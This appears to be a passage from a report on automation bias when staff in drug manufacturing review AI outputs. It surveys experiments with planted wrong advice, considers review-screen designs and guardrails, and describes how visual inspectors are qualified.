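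In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on automation bias and complacency and explained both through attention. Earlier researchers had usually treated the two separately. Complacency means monitoring an automated system too little because it seems to work. Parasuraman and Manzey found that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. It affected experts as well as novices, and practice alone did not remove it.

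### How wrong advice gets accepted

Automation bias can start with the operator searching less. If the operator sees the AI's output, "minor, 0.91", before opening any records, the case already seems to have an answer, and the operator may stop before checking the store's history.

Skitka tested this explanation with 70 students who imagined they were pilots. After a loud bang, the computer reported that engine 1 was on fire, but the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the scenario. Each version stated how reliable the computer and the gauges were. On average, the students did not favour the computer and mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. Another 69 students also showed no average preference in a similar scenario about an overheating car.

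Skitka concluded that people in the flight simulator followed wrong instructions because they had not checked the gauges, rather than because they had dismissed the readings. The scenarios were imaginary, and real operators rarely know exactly how reliable each source is. But the results suggest that a reviewer who reads both the proposal and the store's history may weigh them sensibly.

People are less likely to check AI advice when checking takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and those with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, reports that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify.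 Operators will therefore probably miss more errors if they have to log in to a separate system to see the temperature log.

Failure to look for more information cannot explain every case, because doctors also follow wrong advice about an image they are looking at. Another possible cause is anchoring, in which the first answer a person sees influences their later judgement. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics (DBMI), describes research in which people, including physicians, deferred more to an AI if they saw its recommendation before making their own judgement. A reviewer who has already seen a proposed rating of "minor" may be reassured that the cold store was too warm for only forty minutes. Without the proposal, they might have asked why it failed at all.

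Advice can also do harm by confirming a person's mistake. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a paper on self-diagnosis with AI, cites an experiment in which pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. When the AI's figure matched a pathologist's wrong estimate, it reinforced the error, an effect the researchers called "false confirmation". If a reviewer and a model both wrongly classed a deviation as minor, the reviewer's first judgement, the model's proposal and the final class would all match, so nothing in the record would reveal the mistake.

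A long run of correct outputs also builds trust, and gives the operator good reason to expect the next output to be correct. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues studied the first failure of a decision aid that had repeatedly worked (*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*). Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice did.

Operators can follow wrong advice even if they have a low opinion of the system. The students in Skitka's study thought the aid had announced 81% of events, when it had announced 94%, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions. Students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions tended to follow fewer of them, but the correlation was moderate (−0.44). A reviewer who says that the model makes mistakes may therefore still miss them.

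The evidence on workload is less consistent. Parasuraman and Manzey's review links complacency to divided attention, such as when an inspector has to clear jams while judging vials. Time pressure on a single task may have a different effect. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another experiment in which medical experts estimated tumour cell percentages, time pressure did not change how often they gave up a correct judgement for wrong advice, but it did seem to make their estimates less accurate when they did. Time pressure weakened the effect found in the false-confirmation experiment. Giving reviewers more time may not prevent complacency if they also have to answer calls from production while reviewing.

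Operators can also feel that they share responsibility with the aid. In Skitka's study, students who said the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). Students who had followed the aid may have explained their behaviour this way afterwards, so these correlations do not show whether the feeling came before the errors.

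In another experiment by Skitka, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, and the pairs made no fewer errors of either kind. Across all conditions, participants missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. The second crew member also had multiplication problems to solve, so the experiment did not test an undistracted checker. But a second signature on a deviation could be a similarly weak check if the first reviewer expects the quality manager to find any mistake and the manager assumes that the reviewer has already looked.

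Advice can also make people less willing to admit doubt. In five experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants could answer questions or say that they did not know. Those with access to AI advice that was usually wrong almost stopped saying "I don't know", gave more wrong answers and reported higher confidence. When nothing was at stake, they answered more questions than people without AI but got fewer right. Rewarding accuracy reduced the effect but did not remove it. A rule that reviewers refer doubtful cases to the quality manager may therefore fail because the model's proposal has removed the reviewers' doubt.

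### Why a more reliable model can weaken the operator's checking

In the invented vial counts given earlier, five of the 9,707 "accept" marks were wrong. An inspector who judges 2,000 vials a shift would see about one wrong "accept" per shift. If the model's sensitivity rose from 95% to 99%, the inspector would see about one every five shifts. Checking each accepted vial carefully would take as long as before but find a defect only a fifth as often. The inspector would also rarely learn about a missed crack, so from experience a quick glance would seem to be enough.

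Less careful checking can cancel out a model's improvement. Suppose the inspector catches 80% of the errors the 95% model makes on defective vials, but only 10% of those the 99% model makes. If the inspector wrongly overrides 2% of correct "reject" marks in both cases, the joint sensitivity is 0.971 with either model, even though the 99% model alone misses 40 fewer defective vials per 1,000.

This calculation may be too pessimistic, because an inspector who trusts the model more would probably override fewer correct "reject" marks. If the wrongful override rate fell to 0.5%, the joint sensitivity with the better model would be 0.986, and the line as a whole would perform better even though the inspector would be a weaker safeguard.

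A firm that installs a better model therefore cannot assume that the catch rate it measured with the old one still applies. This matters most where the firm has relied on human review to shorten the model test. The rarity of defects is also a problem for inspectors who work without AI.

### Experiments with planted errors

Researchers can measure automation bias by giving people wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, which the researchers had simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

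| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with right advice | Correct ratings with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column shows, in effect, how often the radiologists corrected wrong suggestions. Even the very experienced group corrected fewer than half. But all three groups also gave a wrong rating in about a fifth of the cases where the suggestion was right. Some of these errors may reflect disagreement about neighbouring categories rather than distrust of the AI. The comparison is between right and wrong advice, so it does not show how well the radiologists would have done without any.

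False alarms can mislead people too. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels), once with AI and once without. Inexperienced readers rated scans as unremarkable in 63% of readings without AI, but in only 23% when the AI had raised a false alarm. For moderately experienced readers the share fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. Each group contributed only 30 readings per condition, so the result for very experienced readers is weak evidence that false alarms don't mislead experts.

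Training in the specific task seems to help people resist wrong AI advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* compared radiology residents (doctors in specialist training) at different stages. On cancer cases, misleading AI output nearly halved the diagnostic accuracy of early-stage residents but hardly affected advanced residents who had completed a period in breast imaging. However, even when the AI was right, early-stage residents chose the correct BI-RADS category in only 44% of cancer cases, so some of their errors probably came from a lack of skill.

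General training in AI does not prevent people from accepting wrong AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, a language model. One group received unmodified recommendations, while the other group's recommendations contained deliberate errors in three cases. According to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, the errors were subtle, but trained doctors should have been able to identify them.

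The group with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and the group with faulty advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The error-free group also named the correct diagnosis as their top choice in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the faulty-advice group. These scores appear to average all six cases, including the three in which the faulty-advice group received sound advice, so the difference was probably larger in the cases where the advice was wrong.

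NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the physicians consulted the model, although they did not have to. Every participant had received the AI training, so the trial does not show whether the training helped. The trial also had no group working without AI advice, and its abstract does not give results by level of experience.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes an experiment with 223 health professionals that did include an unaided baseline. Correct AI advice reportedly improved the chance of an accurate decision by a factor of ten, which presumably refers to the odds. Wrong advice reduced accuracy below the baseline, which is clearer evidence that it causes errors rather than just failing to prevent them.

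Asking operators whether the model misled them is unlikely to reveal much. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), medical students who diagnosed cases with a chatbot did not reliably recognize whether its influence was helpful or harmful.

### Rejecting good advice

Operators can also rely on a model too little, which researchers call under-reliance or algorithm aversion. On the vial line, this leads to wrongful overrides. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that roughly 75% of relevant studies found algorithm aversion, and that the effect was strongest among highly trained experts. Experience may protect these experts from wrong advice partly by making them less willing to accept advice in general.

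*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with members of the public. Participants first made an identification on their own, then received advice from an AI and could change their answer. The public followed wrong advice in 9% of the trials analysed, and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed wrong advice. The experiment tested only commission errors, so it does not show whether participants would have missed something the AI had failed to flag.

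A trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, may also show under-reliance. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises the results. The trial randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without access to a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians therefore gained little from a model that could have helped them a great deal. They may have rejected its good answers, or they may have asked less effective questions than the researchers did and never seen those answers.

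An inspector can rely too much on the AI's "accept" marks and too little on its "reject" marks. On the vial line, "reject" marks are often false alarms and "accept" marks are rarely wrong, so the inspector may dismiss a correct "reject" or follow a false "accept". Either mistake lets a cracked vial through, yet the inspector's overall rate of agreement with the AI could look normal.

### Why the measured rates differ so much

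In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts abandoned a correct judgement to follow wrong AI advice in only about 7% of assessments. They first judged whether the share of tumour cells was above or below 25%, then saw the AI's advice. In 560 assessments, they switched their answer to match the AI's 67 times, which corrected an error in 29 cases and introduced one in 38.

The 7% is the 38 harmful changes divided by all 560 assessments, including those where the AI was right. It is not comparable with the mammography figures, because Dratsch and colleagues counted only cases with wrong advice. As an illustration, if the AI had been wrong in 140 of the assessments, the experts would have abandoned a correct judgement in 27% of those. Quoting 7% as the share of wrong advice that experts follow would therefore greatly understate the risk.

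Whether people see the advice before or after making their own judgement may also matter. The pathology experts, cadets and members of the public all made their own judgement first, which should reduce anchoring. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. A single rate of accepting wrong advice for all operators would therefore mean little.

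Researchers can also overestimate automation bias if they count every accepted error. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue that terms such as "over-reliance" can misrepresent why people make mistakes with computer support, and so lead to the wrong remedy. Suppose a model wrongly accepts 20 vials with faint cracks, and an inspector accepts 12 of them. If the inspector would have missed eight of the 12 without the model, its advice explains only four of the errors. Telling the inspector to trust the model less might prevent those four, but preventing the other eight would require better lighting or more practice with faint cracks.

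### What applies to drug manufacturing

No published experiment appears to have tested how staff in drug manufacturing or pharmacovigilance respond to deliberately wrong AI advice, and comparable work on industrial inspection is hard to find. Amin's pilot on deviation records was not designed to measure this. The packaging-site case in Pharmaceutical Online does not prove automation bias, because the reviewers might have missed the error even without a model.

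The mechanisms probably apply to factories, since nothing about them is specific to doctors or pilots. Reviewing a deviation resembles diagnosing a written case, because both involve reading an account, looking for further evidence and choosing a category. But the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, and a deviation reviewer may have much longer. Inspecting a vial is more like reading a mammogram, but it takes seconds, and the inspector can turn the vial. The flight simulator task resembles work on a busy filling line more than work in a quality office, since the students had to respond to a gauge within ten seconds while steering.

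The measured rates are much less likely to carry over. The mammography experiment gave wrong advice in 12 of the 40 cases that followed the first ten, and the trial in Pakistan did so in three of six. Frequent errors may make people more wary, so inspectors who see one wrong "accept" in 1,900 could do worse than these participants. They could also do better, because they know that a patient could receive the vial and that the firm may hold them responsible. The experiments on "I don't know" answers suggest that higher stakes help only partly, but their reward for accuracy was a weak substitute for the stakes of a real batch.

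Experience is also specific to the task. An inspector with ten years on clear glass may be closer to a novice when the firm switches to brown glass, and a reviewer who knows sterile production may be no better than the model at judging a packaging deviation. Years of service are therefore a poor guide to whether someone will resist wrong advice.

A firm with no data of its own could use a catch rate between 0.20 and 0.45, based on the mammography results, as a cautious planning assumption. Only the very experienced radiologists exceeded 0.38, the break-even catch rate in the earlier example of a model with 95% sensitivity.

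## Designing the review step to reduce over-reliance

A firm can try to help reviewers catch more of the model's errors by changing when and how they see its advice, or how many cases they handle. Each change takes time or money, and some make people follow the model more often whether it is right or wrong.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

In the deviation example, the screen can hide the model's proposed class, "minor", until the reviewer has entered one. The software then saves the reviewer's entry, shows the model's proposal and lets the reviewer keep or change the entry. The reviewer therefore reads the temperature log and the store's history before seeing the model's answer, which should reduce anchoring.

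Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this order in *To Trust or to Think* as one of three "cognitive forcing functions", features that interrupt quick judgements and make people think. They showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI recognised that ingredient in 75% of cases. In the forcing designs, participants either decided before seeing the AI's suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it or saw it only if they clicked a button. In the simpler designs, the suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. The figures below are for choosing the ingredient to remove.

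| | Correct, all cases | Correct when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | Not applicable |
| Suggestion shown at once | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Forcing design | 57% | 27% | 48% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people without AI still did much better on those cases. Overall accuracy barely changed. Since the AI was wrong in a quarter of the cases, the averages imply that accuracy on the other three quarters fell from roughly 72% to 67%. On a vial line, where a false accept is worse than a false reject, a firm might welcome that trade-off.

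The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment supports deciding first no more than it supports a 30-second delay. Participants who preferred and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A firm that chooses its review screen based on staff preference could therefore easily choose the wrong one.

Deciding before seeing the AI's answer can also make people reject good advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 trials in which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. The more confident participants were in their first answer, the less likely they were to switch, even after the analysis accounted for who was right. Only 27 people took part, but the result is plausible. A reviewer who has confidently entered "minor" may keep that rating even when the model's correct rating is "major".

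Saving a person's first judgement, as in the decision record described earlier, shows when advice has changed their mind. A medical review, *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, also recommends this. But *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that if the first judgement and the advice agree, the record does not show whether the person relied on the AI.

In a quality department, the extra entry adds little work because the reviewer should read the records anyway, but the firm loses any time it hoped to save by having the reviewer start from the model's proposal. A reviewer in a hurry can also get around the design by entering "minor" every time and waiting for the advice. On the vial line, one extra second for each of 2,000 vials adds 33 minutes to a shift. The firm could instead hide the mark on a random tenth of the vials until the inspector decides, which would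 add about three minutes but guard against over-reliance only on those vials.

### Showing the model's confidence

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the share of outputs that are correct, so that about 90 of every 100 outputs with a score of 0.90 are right. Neural networks often give scores that are too high. A firm can check calibration by grouping test outputs by score and counting the correct ones in each group. Draft Annex 22 does not require calibration.

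A score that is calibrated in the test can still mislead on the line. Suppose half the test vials are defective and "reject, 0.90" is right nine times out of ten. In the test, that output is therefore nine times as common for defective vials as for good ones. On the line, only one vial in 100 is defective, so the odds of a defect before inspection are 1 to 99. Multiplying by nine gives odds of 1 to 11, so the same "reject, 0.90" is right only about one time in 12. Inspectors who see this every day will learn to ignore the score. The developer has to adjust the scores to the real share of defects before the firm displays them.

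Experiments give little reason to expect that displaying the AI's confidence will do much on its own to reduce over-reliance. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident in their own decisions when the AI's stated certainty was high. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI partners, the AI's confidence was only a weak predictor of whether they switched to its answer. Earlier work cited in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) found that confidence scores helped people adjust their trust but did not by themselves improve joint decisions. The same paper cites a 2022 study in which overstating the AI's confidence made people's final decisions more accurate. Overstatement can help when people follow good advice too rarely, but it would be dangerous in a review step meant to catch wrong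 advice.

A firm can use the score without showing it to reviewers, for example by having the software send doubtful cases to a separate queue.

### Heat maps and other explanations

The experiment most similar to inspection on a vial line took place in a Siemens electronics factory. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), the workers on one shift each inspected 200 product images, with a picture of a faultless product for comparison. Every worker saw a quality score from the AI, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heat map of where the AI located a possible defect. The second row of the table below was calculated from the published averages.

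| | Workers with score only | Workers with score and heat map | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective products detected | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Good products accepted | 95.2% | 99.6% | 98.3% |
| Wrong AI outputs overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | Not applicable |

Workers took about five seconds per image in both groups, so the heat maps did not slow them down. The overrule rates are far above the 0.20 to 0.45 from mammography, perhaps because a missing component is easy to see next to a picture of a complete product. Yet workers with only the score detected fewer defects than the AI alone, so they must have accepted at least 12% of the defective products that the AI had correctly identified. Workers with heat maps detected almost exactly as many defects as the AI and rejected fewer good products.

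That fits how a heat map works. If the model rejects a good vial because of an air bubble, the map highlights the bubble and the inspector can see the mistake, but if the model misses a crack, the map may not highlight anything.

The same team ran a similar experiment with 113 radiologists looking for lung lesions on X-rays. With heat maps, the radiologists followed 82.1% of the AI's correct outputs, compared with 72.4% without. But they overruled only 50.8% of its wrong outputs, compared with 57.7% without. Their accuracy still improved overall, because the AI was right more often than wrong. A lesion is harder to confirm by eye than a missing component, which may explain why the heat maps made the radiologists trust the AI more whether it was right or wrong.

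Other experiments found a similar effect on trust. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), richer displays changed how often people followed the AI but not how well they told right advice from wrong. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), when the AI was wrong, tutors and online workers who used it made more errors than people without AI, whether the suggestion came as a label, written reasoning or highlighted text. By contrast, explanations improved performance in Genc, Ahsen and Zhang's *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension of radiology reports* (2025), in which 4,302 online workers classified reports as normal or abnormal.

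The content of an explanation may matter more than its presence. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. Similarly, instead of describing its reasoning in general terms, a deviation tool could display "peak 9.6 °C, limit 8 °C" with a link to the log so the reviewer can check it.

A heat map can also misrepresent which parts of an image the model relied on. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) compared maps from several networks that classify defects on semiconductor wafers. For one network, the maps highlighted a lower corner of the image for most defect types, away from the defect. An inspector who saw such a map could dismiss a correct "reject". Draft Annex 22 would require a review of heat maps during testing, which is a good opportunity to find such problems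 before inspectors see the maps.

### Training on known failures

A firm can show inspectors real examples of the model's errors, such as vials it tends to accept despite hairline cracks near the neck. The draft would require the intended use description to identify the model's limitations and likely faulty inputs, so much of this material would already exist. For the deviation model, reviewers would practise on recurring faults that it underrates because its inputs don't include earlier events.

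Brian Drapeau (2026) makes a similar proposal for language models in a PharmTech opinion article, *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*. He argues that "understands AI risk" is not testable, but that a firm can test whether a reviewer detects a fabricated reference or an unsupported causal claim in a deviation. He presents no trial of such training. Earlier research cited in *AI, Take the Wheel* provides some indirect support, finding that showing people where and why an AI might fail improved their decisions more than generic explanations did. However, Buçinca and colleagues cite clinical studies in which forcing functions improved diagnosis more than education did.

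Most of the effort goes into keeping the training up to date. A new model version may miss different cracks, so the firm has to collect new examples and retrain inspectors. Otherwise, they might look hard at the neck of the vial and neglect the base. The firm also has to keep the training vials separate from those it uses to qualify inspectors.

### Caseload limits and second readers

The responsibility statement proposed earlier allows 45 minutes per deviation and eight cases a day, which fills six hours. If 12 cases arrive, four have to wait, and so do their batches. A limit therefore works only if the firm has trained substitutes or accepts later batch release. Otherwise the reviewer will probably fit in all 12 by spending only 30 minutes on each.

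The right limit is hard to derive from experiments on AI advice. The Siemens workers had 35 minutes for their task, Buçinca's participants took about 15 minutes on average, and the physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes. Sessions this short are poor evidence of how inspectors perform in the seventh hour of a shift. A firm could compare its own inspectors' results early and late in the shift and set the limit where performance begins to fall.

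Giving experienced reviewers too many cases could make them ignore correct advice as well as miss errors. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave people repeated personal finance decisions with AI advice that was always appropriate. Those who considered themselves experts accepted less of it as the session went on. The researchers attribute this to the effort of comparing each recommendation with one's own opinion.

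A second reader helps most if they judge the case without seeing the first reader's decision. Suppose the model classes 100 deviations too low. In 50 of them, the report shows the mistake, and a reader catches 90%. In the other 50, the reader has to search the store's history and catches only 30%. One reader therefore catches 60 errors. Two readers would catch 84 if their misses were unrelated, but because both struggle with the same cases, they catch about 75. The firm doubles its review time to catch 15 more errors. It also needs a rule for disagreements, such as taking the more serious class, which will lead to more unnecessary investigations.

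The second reader could also work without the model's advice, so that the advice cannot mislead both people. The anchoring experiments support this indirectly, but a second person does not always help. In Skitka's flight simulator, pairs who shared the same aid made as many errors as people working alone. On a vial line, a second full inspection is probably too expensive except for high-risk products. Using the second reader only when the first disagrees with the model costs less, but misses every case in which the first reader and the model agree on a wrong answer.

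### Deciding which outputs to review

In full review, a person examines every case. In sampled review, a person examines a random share, and in flagged review, only the cases the software flags. A site with ten deviations a day can review them all, but inspecting 10,000 vials at ten seconds each takes almost 28 hours.

The usual way to flag cases is to set a confidence threshold and have the model return "undecided" for any case that scores below it. The following example applies a threshold to the 10,000 vials from the earlier table, using an invented score distribution. Of these vials, 100 were defective, and the model accepted five of the defective ones. The inspector examines only the undecided vials, and the model's mark is final for the others.

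| Threshold | Undecided vials | Defective vials among them | Defective vials accepted with a score above the threshold | Inspection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 400 | 12 | 3 | 1 hour 7 minutes |
| 0.95 | 1,500 | 25 | 2 | 4 hours 10 minutes |

At a threshold of 0.80, the inspector receives two of the five defective vials that the model would have accepted and ten that it would have rejected. If the inspector finds all 12, the line rejects 97 of the 100 defective vials. If the inspector finds only nine, the line rejects 94, one fewer than the model would have rejected without a threshold. The "undecided" class therefore improves detection only if people judge the doubtful vials better than the model does.

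Three defective vials pass because the model accepted them with high scores. The camera may have photographed the intact side of a cracked vial, so the image looks exactly like one of a good vial. Raising the threshold to 0.95 catches one of the three but almost quadruples the inspector's work. Even with perfect calibration, if the model accepts 9,000 vials with a score of 0.999, about nine of them will be wrongly accepted.

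Flagged review also means that no person looks at the mark on the 9,600 vials above the threshold before it takes effect, so human review cannot justify testing the model less on those vials. Under the draft, a firm that has reduced its testing may have to review every output anyway.

An "undecided" class can also affect how people treat the AI's remaining advice. In Wolczynski and colleagues' experiment, self-rated experts were more willing to accept an AI's recommendations when it sometimes gave none. It tended to have the opposite effect on others. Because the advice was never wrong, the experiment does not show whether experts would also accept wrong recommendations more often. A firm that keeps full review and adds an "undecided" class should test this with its own inspectors.

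Random sampling does not protect an individual batch. An inspector who examines 5% of the vials accepted at the 0.80 threshold has about a 14% chance of including at least one of the three defective ones. Over many batches, though, the samples can be used to estimate how often confident errors occur, which is not possible when only flagged cases are reviewed. Fixed rules can cover some known weaknesses. For example, the firm could send every vial of a new glass type to full review, or every "minor" proposal from a site the model was not trained on, whatever the score.

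### Checking text written by a language model

A reviewer can check a label by judging the case independently and comparing the answers. A drafted report is harder to check because it contains many separate claims. Suppose a language model summarises the cold-store event and writes that the temperature rose for forty minutes "because the door seal failed". The technician recorded the forty minutes but wrote only that the door was ajar. The model's sentence reads well, and someone who reads only the draft has no reason to question it.

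The reviewer has to trace each claim to a record. If a draft has 40 claims, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong, there is about a one in three chance that it contains at least one error. At one minute per claim, checking takes 40 minutes, which could be longer than it would take to write the summary. The reviewer must then check the records against the draft to find omissions, such as the two earlier temperature drifts.

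The safeguards used for labels are weaker for generated text. Drapeau points out that a language model's probability for the next word does not measure whether a statement is true, so false text can pass a confidence threshold. If a reviewer asks the model to explain a claim, the explanation is also generated text and may not describe how the model arrived at the claim. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluent wording also makes people more trusting, but found no study that had tested this directly.

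A firm can adapt decide-first review by having the reviewer list the main facts from the records before opening the draft. It can also require the software to link each claim to its source passage. Both ideas extend findings from other tasks, so the firm would have to test whether they help with its own documents.

Industry advice tends to assume that human review works. In *AI Needs Human Oversight To Better GMP Documentation* (2026), Anderson reports a panel discussion in which two industry speakers insisted that people must verify AI-assisted records, but gives no figures on how many errors reviewers find. In a poll at the event, 16% of respondents said their organisation used AI or automation in GMP documentation with formal governance and human review.

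### What guardrails can take over

Automated guardrails are best suited to checks with a definite answer. Software can confirm that every batch number and temperature in a draft appears in the source record, that each cited procedure exists and is current, and that no required section is missing. Fatigue does not affect these checks, and automating them gives the reviewer more time for questions that require judgment.

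Such checks cannot establish that the draft makes sense. "Forty minutes" may appear in the source but refer to a different cold store. A guardrail that compares the draft with the records it is given will also miss an earlier deviation if its record was not supplied. Judging whether the evidence supports a failed door seal as the cause requires knowledge of the equipment. A second language model could attempt this, but it may make the same mistakes as the first.

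Suppose a set of drafts contains 50 altered figures and 50 unsupported claims. A reviewer working alone catches 60 of these 100 errors and misses 40. If a guardrail first removes 45 of the altered figures, 55 errors reach the reviewer, who would miss 22 at the same 60% catch rate. The catch rate would probably fall, because most of the remaining errors are unsupported claims, which are harder to catch, and because the drafts now look more reliable. As long as the rate stays above about 27%, the guardrail still reduces the number of missed errors, but a larger share of them will be unsupported claims.

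For its June 2026 workshop, EMA asked experts how reliably guardrails can prevent or detect fabricated data and wrong recommendations, and what evidence would justify relying on them. It also asked how guardrails stay effective when the underlying model changes, and what risks arise when a supplier controls them. A firm that uses a guardrail should therefore test it with deliberately faulty drafts and repeat the test whenever the model or the guardrail changes.

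The reviewer's screen should list what the guardrail checked and what it did not, for example "all temperatures match the log; cause not checked". A green tick marked "passed" would be another piece of automated advice that the reviewer could over-rely on.

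## Qualifying operators and measuring how they use AI advice

A better review screen helps only if the operator can find the model's errors, so the firm has to test each operator. Clause 3.3 of draft Annex 22 would have firms monitor the operator "like any other manual process" if they reduced their model testing, but PIC/S does not explain what that involves. The most useful precedent is the visual inspection of injectable medicines, where firms already qualify inspectors by giving them vials already known to be good or defective and counting their errors.

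### How visual inspectors qualify today

The main requirements are in Annex 1, the part of European GMP on sterile medicines. According to Health Canada's *Annex 1 to the Good manufacturing practices guide* (2024), the European Commission, WHO and PIC/S were to adopt the text in parallel, so firms in many countries follow nearly the same wording.

Under clause 8.31 of the PIC/S version, inspectors should take a qualification test at least once a year, wearing glasses or contact lenses if they normally do. The test vials come from the firm's defect library, which covers all known classes of defect. The firm should consider eyesight checks and worst-case conditions such as a fast conveyor or fatigue. In daily work, it should control the lighting and pace, limit distractions and give inspectors frequent breaks.

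The previous version of Annex 1, quoted in a PDA Letter article, called for regular eyesight checks and frequent breaks, but its paragraph on inspection did not mention a test with known defects. Under the current version, inspectors are tested on whether they find defects. A certificate from a course on AI risks is closer to an eyesight check, because it does not show that the holder would notice a cracked vial that the AI has marked "accept".

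The United States Pharmacopeia (USP) gives advice on the same subject in *〈1790〉 Visual Inspection of Injections*. USP chapters numbered above 1,000, including this one, are not mandatory (ECA Academy, *USP monograph <1790> "Visual Inspection of Injections" comes into force*). The chapter became official in August 2017 and was updated in May 2022 (Shabushnig, 2022). Its 2015 draft already covered test sets and the qualification and requalification of inspectors (ECA Academy, *USP Chapter <1790> Visual Inspection of Injections published*).

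Annex 1 and the pharmacopoeia's general advice don't settle the practical details for a particular line. *Visual Inspection of Medicinal Products for Parenteral Use* (Posset, Krumbein and colleagues, 2025) gives figures based on industry practice.

| | Annex 1 (PIC/S) | Industry guide (Posset and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Requalification | At least once a year | At least every 12 months |
| Defects in the test kit | Appropriate samples from the defect library | All known defects, usually in 10–20% of the units |
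| Length of the test | Takes inspection time and fatigue into account | As many units as an inspector examines between two breaks |
| Pass limits | None given | All critical defects, a preset share of major ones, and a false reject limit of, for example, 5–10% |
| Breaks | Frequent and of appropriate length | At least 5 minutes after 30 minutes of inspection, with a daily maximum of 4 hours as the goal |

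The guide recommends about ten seconds per vial, half against a white background and half against a black one. At that rate, an inspector can examine about 180 vials in 30 minutes, of which 18 would be defective in a kit with 10% defects. If six of the 18 had critical defects and the inspector found them all, the exact 95% confidence interval for the detection rate would still start at 0.54, so a single pass rules out only very poor inspectors.

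A sample training procedure from the biomanufacturing training centre NBC2 has lower limits but more tests. Inspectors must detect at least 70% of known rejects and wrongly reject at most 30% of good units in each of three tests. Suppose each test contains 20 defects of similar difficulty. An inspector who detects 65% in the long run has a 42% chance of finding at least 14 in one test, but only a 7% chance of doing so in all three. But an inspector with a true rate of 80% will fail at least one of the three about a quarter of the time. According to ECA Academy's *Questions & Answers on Manual Visual Inspection (MVI)*, one test is enough after standardised training.

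Advice also differs on fatigue. ECA Academy considers testing at the end of a shift realistic but not mandatory. Posset and colleagues doubt that a firm can simulate fatigue in an exam that may decide whether someone keeps their job, because nervousness counteracts tiredness. Their objection also applies to testing how inspectors use AI advice, since inspectors who know they are being tested will probably check the model's marks more carefully than usual.

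### Detection as a probability

An inspector may reject a vial with a small particle in the morning and accept it in the afternoon, so ISPE sees drawbacks in judging inspection by a simple pass or fail. Knapp and Kushner introduced an alternative in 1980 for comparing inspection machines with people. A3P's *Improving the efficiency & reliability of AVI qualification* (2023) calls it the most commonly used method for this purpose.

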